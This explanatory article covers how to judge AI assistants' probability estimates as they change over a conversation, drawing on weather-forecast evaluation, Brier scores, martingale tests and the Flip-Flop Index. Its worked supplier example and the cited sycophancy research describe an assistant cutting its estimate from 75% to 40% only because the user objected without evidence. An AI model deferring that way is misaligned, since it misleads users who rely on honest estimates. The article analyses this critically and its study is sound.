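# How far to trust AI probability estimates that change during a conversation

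## Why an estimate changes during a conversation

People ask AI assistants for probabilities, such as the chance that a shipment will arrive or a bill will pass. An assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies) will usually give a number. That number often changes as the conversation continues, so someone who has to make a decision ends up with several answers to one question. Weather services have dealt with a similar difficulty for decades, because they update their forecast for the same day every few hours.

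Suppose a buyer at a small factory asks an assistant on a Monday whether a supplier will deliver an order of pumps by Friday of the following week. The buyer mentions that the supplier has been late before, and the assistant answers 60%. The buyer then pastes in a notice showing that the pumps left the warehouse that morning, and the assistant raises its estimate to 75%. The buyer replies, "I still don't believe it," without adding any information about the order, and the assistant lowers its estimate to 40%. Finally, twenty minutes into the conversation, the buyer asks the assistant to work through the dates on the notice. Transit takes four working days and customs one or two, which leaves some slack unless customs holds the pumps, so the assistant answers 70%.

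The four numbers form an *estimate stream*, the successive probabilities that one source gives for the same event. Each change from one number to the next is a *revision*, and the revisions here are +15, −35 and +30 points. The estimate rose to 75% because of new evidence. It fell to 40% because the AI deferred to the buyer, who had offered an opinion but no facts. It rose to 70% because of further reasoning on evidence already in the conversation, though most of that rise reversed the previous drop. Random variation affects all four numbers. If the buyer had sent the same first message in a new chat, the reply might have been 57% or 63%.

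Evidence and reasoning can improve an estimate. Noise and deference can land nearer the truth only by luck.

### Scoring a probability

Whether or not the pumps arrive on time, that single outcome cannot prove an estimate of 70% right or wrong. Checking the assistant's estimates requires many deliveries. If it gives 70% to a hundred orders and about seventy arrive on time, it has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match the frequencies. If only fifty arrive on time, it is overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tested models on questions from prediction markets, advises readers to expect errors in 20 to 30% of the cases where a model states 90% confidence or more, whereas a calibrated source would err in at most 10%.

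However, calibration alone is not enough. Suppose the supplier delivers 14 of 20 orders on time. An assistant that answers 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the buyer tell one order from another. A better assistant gives 90% for ten of the orders, and nine of them arrive on time. It gives 50% for the other ten, and five arrive on time. This assistant is just as well calibrated, and its estimates also show the buyer which orders need a backup.

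The *Brier score* reflects the difference. Glenn Brier published it in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice for AI forecasts too. The score for one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores, and lower is better. A constant 50% scores 0.25. The assistant that always says 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The more discriminating one averages 0.09 on its first ten orders and 0.25 on the rest, for an overall score of 0.17.

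Scoring forecasts by their squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.193 by giving the completion rate of older trials every time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.101, but the models recognised many of the trials from their training data, so some of that score reflects memory.

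Applied to the supplier conversation, the Brier score gives an awkward result:

| Estimate | What came just before it | Score if the pumps arrive on time | Score if they arrive late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The buyer's question | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 75% | The dispatch notice | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 40% | An objection without evidence | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 70% | A check of the dates | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the pumps come late, the estimate with the least support in the conversation gets the best score, so one outcome cannot settle whether a revision made sense. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges a revision by the support available when the model makes it, because good evidence sometimes misleads and a baseless claim sometimes turns out true. On that view, a *warranted revision* is one that new evidence or a corrected error justifies. An *unsupported revision*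 is one based on nothing relevant to the event, however well it scores.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from an assistant is to ask for one, in words or figures. Developers with access to the model's output probabilities can instead check how probable the tokens (word fragments) in a given answer were. They can also ask the same question twenty times and count the answers, so that fourteen answers of "yes, on time" give 70%. Someone using an ordinary chat window normally sees only the stated estimate. Strictly, these methods measure confidence that an answer is correct, but for a yes-or-no event, confidence in "yes" is also the estimated probability of the event.

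The methods can give very different estimates, and so can two uses of the same method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and measured its token probabilities, changing only the text before it. Across five open models, average confidence was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A product that changes its method or prompt between turns could therefore show the buyer a large revision that no new evidence prompted.

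Researchers have not settled which method is best. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for models that write out long working before they answer, stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than agreement among a few repeated answers does. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement among repeated answers was usually the best calibrated method on quiz questions with accumulating clues, while stated confidence was poorly calibrated. However, they used older open models, and calibration is a different test from separating right answers from wrong ones.

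### What each cause does to the estimate

New evidence is the best-supported reason for changing an estimate. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 real events at successive past dates, with a news archive that stopped at each date. The average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's course to 0.606 in the last. (Their version adds up the errors over every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2, so these figures can't be compared with those above.) Without the archive and other research tools, the models stayed near 0.769 throughout, about what equal odds on every outcome would score. From one date to the next, the score improved by 0.071 where the most new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 where the least had.

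Further reasoning improves estimates less consistently. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models how confident they were before they attempted a problem and again after they had answered it. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved its Brier score from 0.231 to 0.140. On logic puzzles its score worsened from 0.316 to 0.456, while GPT-5.4 improved. Judging one's own solution to a puzzle is a different task from estimating the odds of a late shipment. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to AI forecasters, is a closer comparison. There, GPT-5.5 forecast better with more reasoning effort, but most of the gain came from the step from no reasoning to some, and its performance then levelled off. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), however, found no consistent trend with reasoning effort across nine models that produced numerical estimates. *Do Large Language Models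 Know What They Don't Know?* suggests one possible explanation, that a longer chain of reasoning sometimes just builds a case for the first guess. In the supplier example, working through the dates is more promising than a bare request to think harder because it uses facts in the notice that the assistant may have passed over.

Forecasts can vary fairly little at random when the prompt stays identical. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. The standard deviation between repeats was therefore about a fifth of the standard deviation across all forecasts.

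The buyer can roughly measure the random variation in estimates by sending the identical first message in several fresh chats. If the answers have a standard deviation of, say, 4 points, the difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. A move from 60% to 63% could then easily be random, while the buyer's 35-point drop is about six times the standard deviation and needs another explanation. Variation of this size also has little effect on average accuracy, because noise that averages zero adds only its variance, here 0.04² = 0.0016, to the expected Brier score. This test probably understates the variation in real conversations, where no two messages have the same wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that rewording a question without changing its meaning frequently changed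 the answer.

Deference is hard to separate from legitimate updating. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model handles a user's assertion much as it handles other information in the conversation, and errs by giving the assertion more weight than its support deserves. The buyer's doubt deserves some weight, because buyers know their suppliers, so a drop from 75% to 72% might be defensible. A drop to 40% is out of proportion to one sentence of disbelief. If the assistant reliably gives way to *pushback*, an objection that brings no new evidence, the buyer could have predicted the drop. A predictable drop violates the *martingale property* of rational estimates, the rule that the expected next estimate equals the present one.

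The size of a revision does not show what caused it. Guo and Cui (2026) observe in *BeliefScope* that a relevant fact and a pushy customer can move a model to the same conclusion. To tell the two apart, they wrote four versions of each of 36 scenarios, with and without the fact and with and without the pressure, and compared the answers. The buyer has only one version of the conversation, and so has to look at what new facts or pressure came up between one estimate and the next.

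### The comparison with weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have the same problem in a simpler form. *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2024) explains that global centres typically issue a new forecast every 6 to 12 hours, each starting from the latest observations. The forecasts for a given Saturday make up an estimate stream in which every entry has a known *lead time*, the interval between issuing the forecast and the event. After Saturday, the service records what happened. But people have to act before then, and *Jumpiness*, a guide for forecasters published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), warns that sudden changes can push customers into precautions that are expensive or hard to reverse. This gave the services a practical reason to study *jumpiness*, meaning how much successive forecasts for the same event differ.

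Weather forecasters can also express doubt within a single forecast. The atmosphere magnifies small errors in the starting measurements, so a forecasting centre runs its model many times, usually 20 to 50, from slightly different starting conditions. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If 14 of 20 runs bring rain, the chance of rain is roughly 70%. An ensemble also shows which later revisions should be surprising. In Richardson's example, Monday's ensemble has a tropical cyclone reaching land somewhere in Texas. Tuesday's ensemble is consistent with Monday's if it narrows the landfall to one part of that coast. But if it moves the landfall to Florida, something was wrong, because Monday's runs should have included Florida among the possibilities.

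Twenty answers from an AI to the same question are a worse guide to uncertainty than a weather ensemble. A forecasting centre varies its runs to reflect the uncertainty in its measurements, while the AI's answers differ because of random choices made as it generates text. All twenty answers might be 70% and rest on the same mistake about customs.

The comparison with weather forecasts is weak in other ways. A weather model computes from observations, not customers' reactions, whereas an assistant receives the buyer's disbelief in the same conversation as the dispatch notice. Customers can influence human forecasters more than their models. The ECMWF guide lets forecasters soften a sudden jump to keep customers' trust, but says that this makes forecasts less accurate over many cases. Weather models also run at fixed hours, whatever the last run showed, while the buyer decides when to ask again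 and probably does so more readily after an unwelcome answer.

Later weather forecasts are better on average, but not always. The ECMWF guide reports that, for pressure in northern Europe, a forecast 12 or 24 hours older beat the latest one about 15% of the time at two days ahead and about 40% at six. In a conversation, later estimates can't be assumed to be better even on average, because twenty minutes barely shortens a lead time of eleven days and the next message may contain no evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such a message in a game where a model guesses a city from clues, replacing a clue with an exchange that only confirmed that the hint was valid. Most measures of confidence for the open model Qwen2.5-72B held steady or fell, but its confidence that its guess was correct, read from token probabilities, rose from 52% to 67%. That is about as much as the supplier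 estimate rose after the dispatch notice.

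## What rational revision looks like

The AI has given four estimates in the supplier conversation, and the outcome is not yet known. The buyer can still check whether the estimates are consistent with each other, because a rational forecaster's revisions follow rules that hold whatever the evidence turns out to be. "Rational" here means *Bayesian*, as it often does in statistics and economics. A Bayesian forecaster starts from a reasonable probability (the *prior*) and adjusts it for each piece of evidence by exactly the amount the laws of probability require.

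### Why revisions should average zero

Suppose 60 of 100 orders like the buyer's will arrive on time. The assistant can't tell which ones, so it gives each order a 60% chance. The next day, 50 of the orders have cleared customs. Of these, 45 will arrive on time, as will 15 of the 50 still waiting. The assistant should now give 90% to each cleared order and 30% to each of the others. The average estimate is still 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. It has to be, because the customs news only splits the orders into two groups and doesn't change how many will arrive on time.

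The argument works for any evidence. Let y be the outcome, 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. A rational estimate pₜ is the average of y over all the cases that match the forecaster's information at time t. New information splits those cases into smaller groups, and pₜ₊₁ is the average of y in whichever group the actual case belongs to. Averaging the group averages, weighted by the size of each group, gives back the overall average:

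E[pₜ₊₁ | information at t] = pₜ

Rational probability estimates have the martingale property. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, note that revisions therefore have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so a rise is no reason to expect another rise.

The expected change in a rational estimate is zero, but rises need not be as common as falls. Suppose an order will arrive on time unless customs holds it, and there is a 5% chance of a hold on each of the next ten days. The chance that it arrives on time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After one day without a hold, the chance is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The estimate therefore has a 95% chance of rising by 3 points on the first day and a 5% chance of falling by 60. If an assistant's estimate rises slightly every day for a week, that alone does not show an error.

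The rule also depends on what the forecaster knows. If the buyer already has the dispatch notice, the buyer can predict that the estimate will rise. The assistant can't, so the rise from 60% to 75% doesn't break the rule. The buyer's objection, however, shouldn't change the estimate, because the buyer would have typed the same words in reply to any number and they carry no information about the pumps.

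### Movement and uncertainty reduction

A rule about averages is hard to check against a handful of estimates. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn it into a comparison of two quantities anyone can calculate from a series of estimates. *Movement* is the sum of the squared revisions. *Uncertainty* at an estimate p is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. It is also the Brier score a calibrated forecaster should expect after stating p. *Uncertainty reduction* is the uncertainty at the first estimate minus the uncertainty at the last, and it is negative if the forecaster ends up less sure. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction.

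The proof takes a few lines. For one revision from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

When multiplied out, the q² terms cancel and the rest simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecaster states p, the expected value of q is also p by the martingale property, so the whole expression has an expected value of zero. Adding up the revisions gives the same result for a stream of any length, with any kind of evidence.

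The formula also shows that movement exceeds uncertainty reduction when estimates above 50% tend to fall and estimates below 50% tend to rise. The comparison therefore measures drift back towards 50%, and it can't detect a mistake in a revision that starts at exactly 50%.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two fair coins tossed one after the other. The prior probability that both land heads is 1/4.

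| Tosses | Estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so expected movement is (5/16 + 5/16 + 1/16 + 1/16) ÷ 4 = 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and none of it remains after the second toss. Movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average, since each individual sequence has movement of either 5/16 or 1/16.

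Because each change is squared, one jump of 30 points counts for 0.09, while three 10-point steps in the same direction add up to 0.03. If movement were instead the total distance covered, a rational forecaster could cover any distance in tiny steps back and forth, and no such equality would hold.

### What the supplier conversation can prove

The revisions of +15, −35 and +30 points give movement of 0.0225 + 0.1225 + 0.09 = 0.235. Uncertainty fell from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, a reduction of 0.03. Movement was therefore almost eight times the amount expected from the reduction in uncertainty, an excess of 0.205. By the formula for a single revision, the drop after the buyer's objection contributed 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 of that excess.

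Repeated large revisions that leave a forecaster no more certain are suspicious, because a forecaster who keeps making them should on average be learning something and become more certain. But a rational forecaster can easily produce a single series of estimates like this. If the buyer's second message had reported a customs hold and the third had reported that the hold was lifted, the same four estimates might have been sensible.

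A single stream of forecasts can be misleading. Four days ahead, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) gave New York City a 14% chance of tropical-storm-force winds in the 24 hours from the morning of 29 October 2012. As Hurricane Sandy approached, the NHC raised this to 31%, 42%, 80% and then 92%. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) reproduces these forecasts. Movement was 0.20 and uncertainty fell by only 0.05, a ratio of about four. Yet every revision went the same way, and the winds came. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty because something with a 14% chance happened, as it should 14% of the time. In an election forecast from the same paper, movement was smaller than the fall in uncertainty. FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting site, gave the Republicans a 42.5% chance of winning the US Senate in July 2012. In the selection of forecasts that Regnier lists,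 this rose to 55% and then fell in stages to 4.7%. Including the final step to zero when they lost, movement was 0.12, half the initial uncertainty of 0.24.

Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be too much in a single stream that runs until the outcome is known. The expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a prior of 50%. Movement is never negative, so it can reach twenty times its average at most 5% of the time, which puts the limit at 5. They lower the limit to 2.69 by also using a bound on the variance. A longer proof gives 2.07, and numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.31. The supplier conversation started from nearly the same uncertainty, and its movement is well below these limits. Counting the last step to the outcome, it would be 0.325 if the pumps arrived on time and 0.725 if they were late. The estimate would have to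 swing by 35 points eleven times to pass 1.31.

These limits are lenient because they allow for every possible pattern of evidence. If the evidence came as a long series of independent signals, each 75% accurate, rational movement would exceed about 0.65 only 5% of the time. The movement in this conversation would exceed that stricter limit if the pumps were late. But the buyer has no grounds for using it, because one dispatch notice and a complaint are not a long series of independent signals.

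Even almost no movement in a single series of estimates doesn't prove that the revision was irrational either. In the customs-hold example, rational estimates for an order that goes smoothly make ten small rises, whose squares add up to almost zero.

The comparison becomes useful when someone collects many streams and tests whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only once total movement reaches at least 3, which would take 13 conversations like the buyer's. Detecting mild errors takes more data than that. When they simulated a forecaster who gave each signal 20% too much weight, the test detected the error in 23% of samples of 30 streams and 62% of samples of 100. Selecting conversations because they looked erratic would bias the test, since even rational streams chosen that way would show excess movement.

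### Noise and rounding

Random variation in the estimates adds movement without reducing uncertainty. Suppose each stated estimate is an underlying estimate plus an independent error with variance σ². Every revision then includes the difference between two errors, which adds 2σ² to its expected square. The errors alter the measured uncertainty by the same expected amount at the start and at the end, so the expected reduction in uncertainty doesn't change. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the extra movement is 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 per revision, or about 0.01 over the three revisions in the supplier conversation. The standard deviation would have to be about 18 points to account for the full excess of 0.205.

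The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is more sensitive to noise than the difference between them. In a conversation with no new evidence, uncertainty should not fall on average, so even slight noise can make the ratio very large. Noise matters much less when plenty of evidence arrives. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received 20 signals and reported their estimates with some error. When 95% of reports of a true 50% fell within a band 10 points wide, the ratio rose from 1 to 1.022. Doubling the width of the band raised it to 1.084.

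Rounding can also inflate movement, though its net effect is erratic. If an assistant rounds to the nearest 5 points, a change from 62% to 63% appears as a jump from 60% to 65%, while a change from 63% to 67% disappears. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 5 left the ratio at 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10 raised it to 1.094. When the signals' accuracy was varied, rounding to the nearest 5 produced ratios between 0.986 and 1.050.

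Augenblick and Rabin add that large random swings may be a failure of rationality rather than a measurement problem. That seems the right way to treat random swings in an AI assistant's estimates, because the buyer can act only on the stated number. The swings make that number worse, whatever the model computes internally.

### Calibrated at every turn and still wrong

A forecaster can be calibrated every time it gives an estimate and still revise badly. Suppose an order has a 50% chance of arriving on time, and the buyer receives two independent tracking reports. Each report reads "on schedule" for 80% of orders that will be on time and "delayed" for 80% of orders that will be late. A forecaster that uses only the latest report answers 80% after "on schedule" and 20% after "delayed". These estimates are calibrated, but the second one ignores the first report.

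This forecaster is perfectly calibrated after each report, because 80% of the orders with a favourable report arrive on time. But after the first favourable report, the chance that the second is also favourable is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The expected next estimate is 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 60.8%. Anyone who knows the forecaster's method can predict an average drop of about 19 points.

A Bayesian uses both reports. Two favourable reports give a probability of 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and conflicting reports cancel out, leaving 50%. After one favourable report, the Bayesian's expected next estimate is 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, the same as the current estimate.

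Calibration doesn't reveal the error because the second 80% covers two kinds of order. Orders arrive on time 94% of the time when both reports were favourable and 50% of the time when the first was unfavourable. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, these rates average 80%. The buyer gets less accurate forecasts as a result. The Bayesian's expected Brier score improves from 0.16 after one report to 0.118 after two, while the other forecaster's stays at 0.16.

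Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction reveals the error of using only the latest report. The forecaster who does this has expected movement of 0.205 and expected uncertainty reduction of 0.09, while for the Bayesian both are 0.132. An assistant that relied almost entirely on the last message in a conversation would have the same fault, and testing its calibration turn by turn would not reveal it.

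### Which errors cause too much movement, and which too little

Augenblick and Rabin describe four common biases using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. For a signal that is 80% accurate, the strength is 4 if it favours the event and 1/4 if it doesn't. A biased forecaster gives too much or too little weight to one of these two factors, which they model by raising that factor to a power other than 1.

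In the example, the prior is 20% and the signal is 80% accurate. The biased forecasters in the table square a factor they overweight and take the square root of one they underweight.

| Forecaster | Estimate after a favourable signal | Estimate after an unfavourable signal | Expected next estimate | Movement relative to uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 6% | 20.0% | Equal |
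| Overreacts to the signal | 80% | 2% | 26.6% | Too much |
| Neglects earlier information | 67% | 11% | 28.9% | Too much |
| Underreacts to the signal | 33% | 11% | 18.2% | Too little |
| Has confirmation bias | 20% | 2% | 7.4% | Too little |

Overreaction raises the expected next estimate because an estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. An exaggerated favourable signal adds 30 points more than it should, while an exaggerated unfavourable one subtracts only 4 points too many. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to earlier information, in this case whatever first put the estimate at 20%, so the estimate moves back towards 50%. Confirmation bias strengthens the existing view. The forecaster in the table thinks the event is unlikely, so the estimate doesn't change even when there is good evidence for the event.

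Looking at movement and certainty separately helps to tell these errors apart. An overreacting forecaster moves too much and becomes too certain. One who neglects earlier information also moves too much but never becomes certain enough, because each update discards some of that information. An underreacting forecaster moves too little and remains too uncertain. One with strong confirmation bias makes few changes and is too certain, at least until the outcome is known, and must then make one very large revision if the confident forecast was wrong.

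Underweighting the earlier odds even slightly has a surprisingly large effect when it happens at every update. In simulations with 20 signals, raising the earlier odds to the power 0.95 at each step produced 14% too much movement, and a power of 0.75 produced 144% too much. Exaggerating each signal by a power of 1.25 produced 27% too much movement.

The same person may overreact on one occasion and underreact on another. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports an experiment in which 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated how likely it was that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits to make the card weak or strong evidence. Participants treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was,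 and gave strong evidence too little weight. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that people switch from overreacting to underreacting at a signal accuracy of about 64%. They attribute this to people usually knowing which way to revise but not how far, and so revising by a moderate amount. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chances during a hypothetical game made the same errors, overreacting to baskets in the first quarter and underreacting to those in the fourth.

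### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three large sets of probabilities, adding the known outcome to the end of the human forecasters' series. They divided average movement by average uncertainty reduction, a ratio that should be 1 if revision is rational.

| Source of the probabilities | Size of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters of world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
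| FanGraphs, a website that updates win probabilities during baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange | 286,257 sporting events | 1.046 |

The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points when the estimate was 50%. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among forecasters who gave more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. However, the organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so the volunteers had less reason than professionals to revise carefully.

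The baseball algorithm has a slight fault in the opposite direction: its estimates moved about 7% too little. It finds past games in the same situation and counts how many the team went on to win. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several ways this could go wrong. Past games may be a poor guide to present ones. If the algorithm defines a situation too narrowly, it has few games to count, and its estimates become noisy. If it defines the situation too broadly, it can leave out relevant history. For example, a team that led 2–0 and now leads 2–1 gets the average for all teams leading 2–1, although the earlier score might still be informative. An algorithm that leaves out history in this way remains calibrated, like the forecaster who uses only the latest report.

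Betfair came closest to equality. When Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades, which seem to add noise to prices, the ratio fell to 1.012. But an average near 1 can conceal errors that cancel out. In data on sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index, Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement long before the outcome and too little shortly before it.

Much larger failures are possible. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied a version of the test to a national survey of American workers' wage expectations. Movement was 518% of uncertainty reduction, and the paper's simulations indicate that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess movement.

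Researchers can run such a test without knowing the right probability or even what evidence the forecaster saw. This makes it useful for AI estimates, and they have begun to apply martingale tests to language models. However, a forecaster can be consistently wrong and still pass. For instance, someone who never reads the dispatch notice still satisfies the equality, because a rational person who had not received the notice would give the same estimates.

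### A norm for forecasts at several lead times

For decades, weather services evaluated their probabilities for each lead time separately. Regnier (2018), in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, proposes a norm for the whole sequence of forecasts. In the 2014 paper's practical version, nobody should be able to use the forecasts issued so far to produce one that scores better, on average, than the latest.

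Regnier derives several properties from this norm, including the martingale property and calibration at every lead time. The expected score must improve with each new forecast, and earlier forecasts should add no information to the latest one. That last requirement means that an event given 90% a week ahead must be as likely as one given 90% the day before, although a good forecaster can seldom justify 90% a week ahead.

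Rationally revised forecasts need not look smooth. Regnier quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote in 1987 that "efficient forecasts appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly". Smoother forecasts incorporate news gradually, which makes their revisions predictable. If a forecasting service has evidence for a 20-point rise but reports a rise of only 10 points, its next revision should be upward.

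Regnier constructs two forecasting systems to show how ordinary checks can miss a breach of the norm. Both systems first give a forecast of 60% or 40%, and later give one of 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated at each stage, and their Brier scores improve from 0.240 to 0.160. In one system, later forecasts average 60% after an early forecast of 60%. In the other, they average 44%, which is lower than the 47% average after an early forecast of 40%.

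In the faulty system, the early forecast contains information that the later one has lost. When a later 80% follows an early 60%, the event always happens, but when it follows an early 40%, the event happens only 72% of the time. Combining the two forecasts improves the final Brier score from 0.160 to 0.149. Foster and Stine offer a more general fix, a filter that reduces excess volatility in a series of forecasts and guarantees a lower average squared error. They tried it on predictions of professional basketball games.

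The norm assumes that the event stays the same and that the forecaster keeps all its earlier information. Either assumption can fail with an AI assistant. "By Friday" and "by the end of the week" describe different events, and an estimate from a new chat doesn't account for the dispatch notice unless the buyer pastes it in again. Changes between such estimates don't measure how well the assistant updates.

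Regnier tested the norm on the NHC's wind-speed probabilities, which give the chance that sustained winds at a particular place will reach 34, 50 or 64 knots. According to NHC's *About Windspeed Probabilities*, the centre bases them on its recent errors in forecasting storm track and intensity, and allows for variation in storm size. Regnier found evidence that forecasters could improve these probabilities and statistical election forecasts using only the predictors they already had.

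## How weather services measure flip-flopping

Regnier's norm is about whether forecasters use everything they know, but people who rely on a forecast tend to notice simply that it went up and then came back down. Weather forecasters worry about such reversals too, and hesitate to change a published forecast if they may soon have to change it back. *Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Foley and colleagues, 2018) measures these reversals with a number that anyone can calculate from the forecasts alone.

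### The Flip-Flop Index

The *Flip-Flop Index* takes n successive forecasts for the same event. Add up the sizes of the revisions, ignoring their direction. Then subtract the range of the sequence (the highest forecast minus the lowest) and divide by n − 2:

Flip-Flop Index = [Σ|fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ| − (max f − min f)] ÷ (n − 2)

scores' *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for a software package that evaluates forecasts, uses a week of temperature forecasts for one day: 21, 23, 18, 20, 26, 25 and 28°C. The revisions are 2, 5, 2, 6, 1 and 3 degrees, which add up to 19. The range is 28 − 18 = 10, so the index is (19 − 10) ÷ 5 = 1.8°C. A steadier sequence with the same first and last forecasts, 21, 23, 23, 24, 25, 26 and 28, has revisions totalling 7 and a range of 7. Its index is zero.

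Subtracting the range keeps the index from penalising a trend. A sequence that includes both 18 and 28 degrees has to move at least 10 degrees in total, and a steady trend from one to the other moves exactly 10. Any movement beyond the range comes from going back and forth. The index averages this extra movement over the n − 2 places where a sequence of n forecasts can change direction. For probabilities, the maximum is 100 points, which a forecaster reaches only by alternating between 0% and 100%.

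The supplier estimates of 60%, 75%, 40% and 70% have revisions totalling 80 points and a range of 35. The index is (80 − 35) ÷ 2 = 22.5 percentage points.

*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains what that figure means in practice, using decision thresholds. Suppose the buyer orders backup pumps whenever the estimate is below some threshold and cancels them when it rises above. With a threshold of 50%, the buyer orders after the third estimate and cancels after the fourth, which makes two changes of plan. With a threshold of 65%, there are three changes, and with a threshold of 30% or 80%, there are none. The index is the number of changes after the first, added up over every possible threshold and divided by n − 2. Here there is one extra change for thresholds between 40% and 60%, two between 60% and 70%, and one between 70% and 75%, so the sum is (1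 × 20) + (2 × 10) + (1 × 5) = 45. Dividing by n − 2 gives 22.5 again.

Even a perfectly rational forecaster sometimes flip-flops, so the target for the index should not be zero. In the two-coin example from the previous section, heads followed by tails produces estimates of 25%, 50% and 0%, for an index of 25 points. The other three sequences score zero, so a perfectly rational forecaster averages 6.25 points. Some flip-flopping is unavoidable because, by the martingale property, an estimate that can still change after a rise must sometimes fall.

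The index is most useful for comparing two forecasting systems on the same events. Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues adapted it to wind direction, where 350° and 10° are close together. They compared the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's official forecasts, which meteorologists prepare by hand, with an automated blend of models, using the last three daily forecasts before each event in southern Australia in winter 2020. The index exceeded 30° in 2.5% of the official sequences and 0.5% of the automated ones. The automated forecasts were also slightly more accurate at those lead times, and the results supported the Bureau's growing reliance on them. *AICON* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a machine-learning weather model over ICON, a conventional model, for surface wind, humidity, pressure and precipitation.

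Comparing flip-flopping across different sets of events is riskier. In northern Australia, wind forecasts flip-flopped more in summer than in winter, which Griffiths and colleagues attribute to the less stable summer climate, not to a difference in skill. An assistant that answers questions about volatile markets will probably flip-flop more than one that answers questions about deliveries, regardless of their quality.

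### Counting large swings

A user may not care about small changes at all. Ruth, Glahn and colleagues (2009), in *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age*, devised a *forecast convergence score* for the US National Weather Service that counts only swings above a chosen threshold. They used 3°F for temperatures and 40 percentage points for the chance of rain. The score also needs the outcome, and combines four terms:

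Score = (T₁ + T₂) ÷ (T₃ + T₄)

- T₁ is the number of acceptable revisions. A revision is acceptable if it is smaller than the threshold or brings the forecast closer to the next one. For the final forecast, the outcome serves as the next one.
- T₂ is the difference between the first and last forecasts, divided by the threshold.
- T₃ is the total number of revisions.
- T₄ is the sum of the sizes of the revisions, divided by the threshold.

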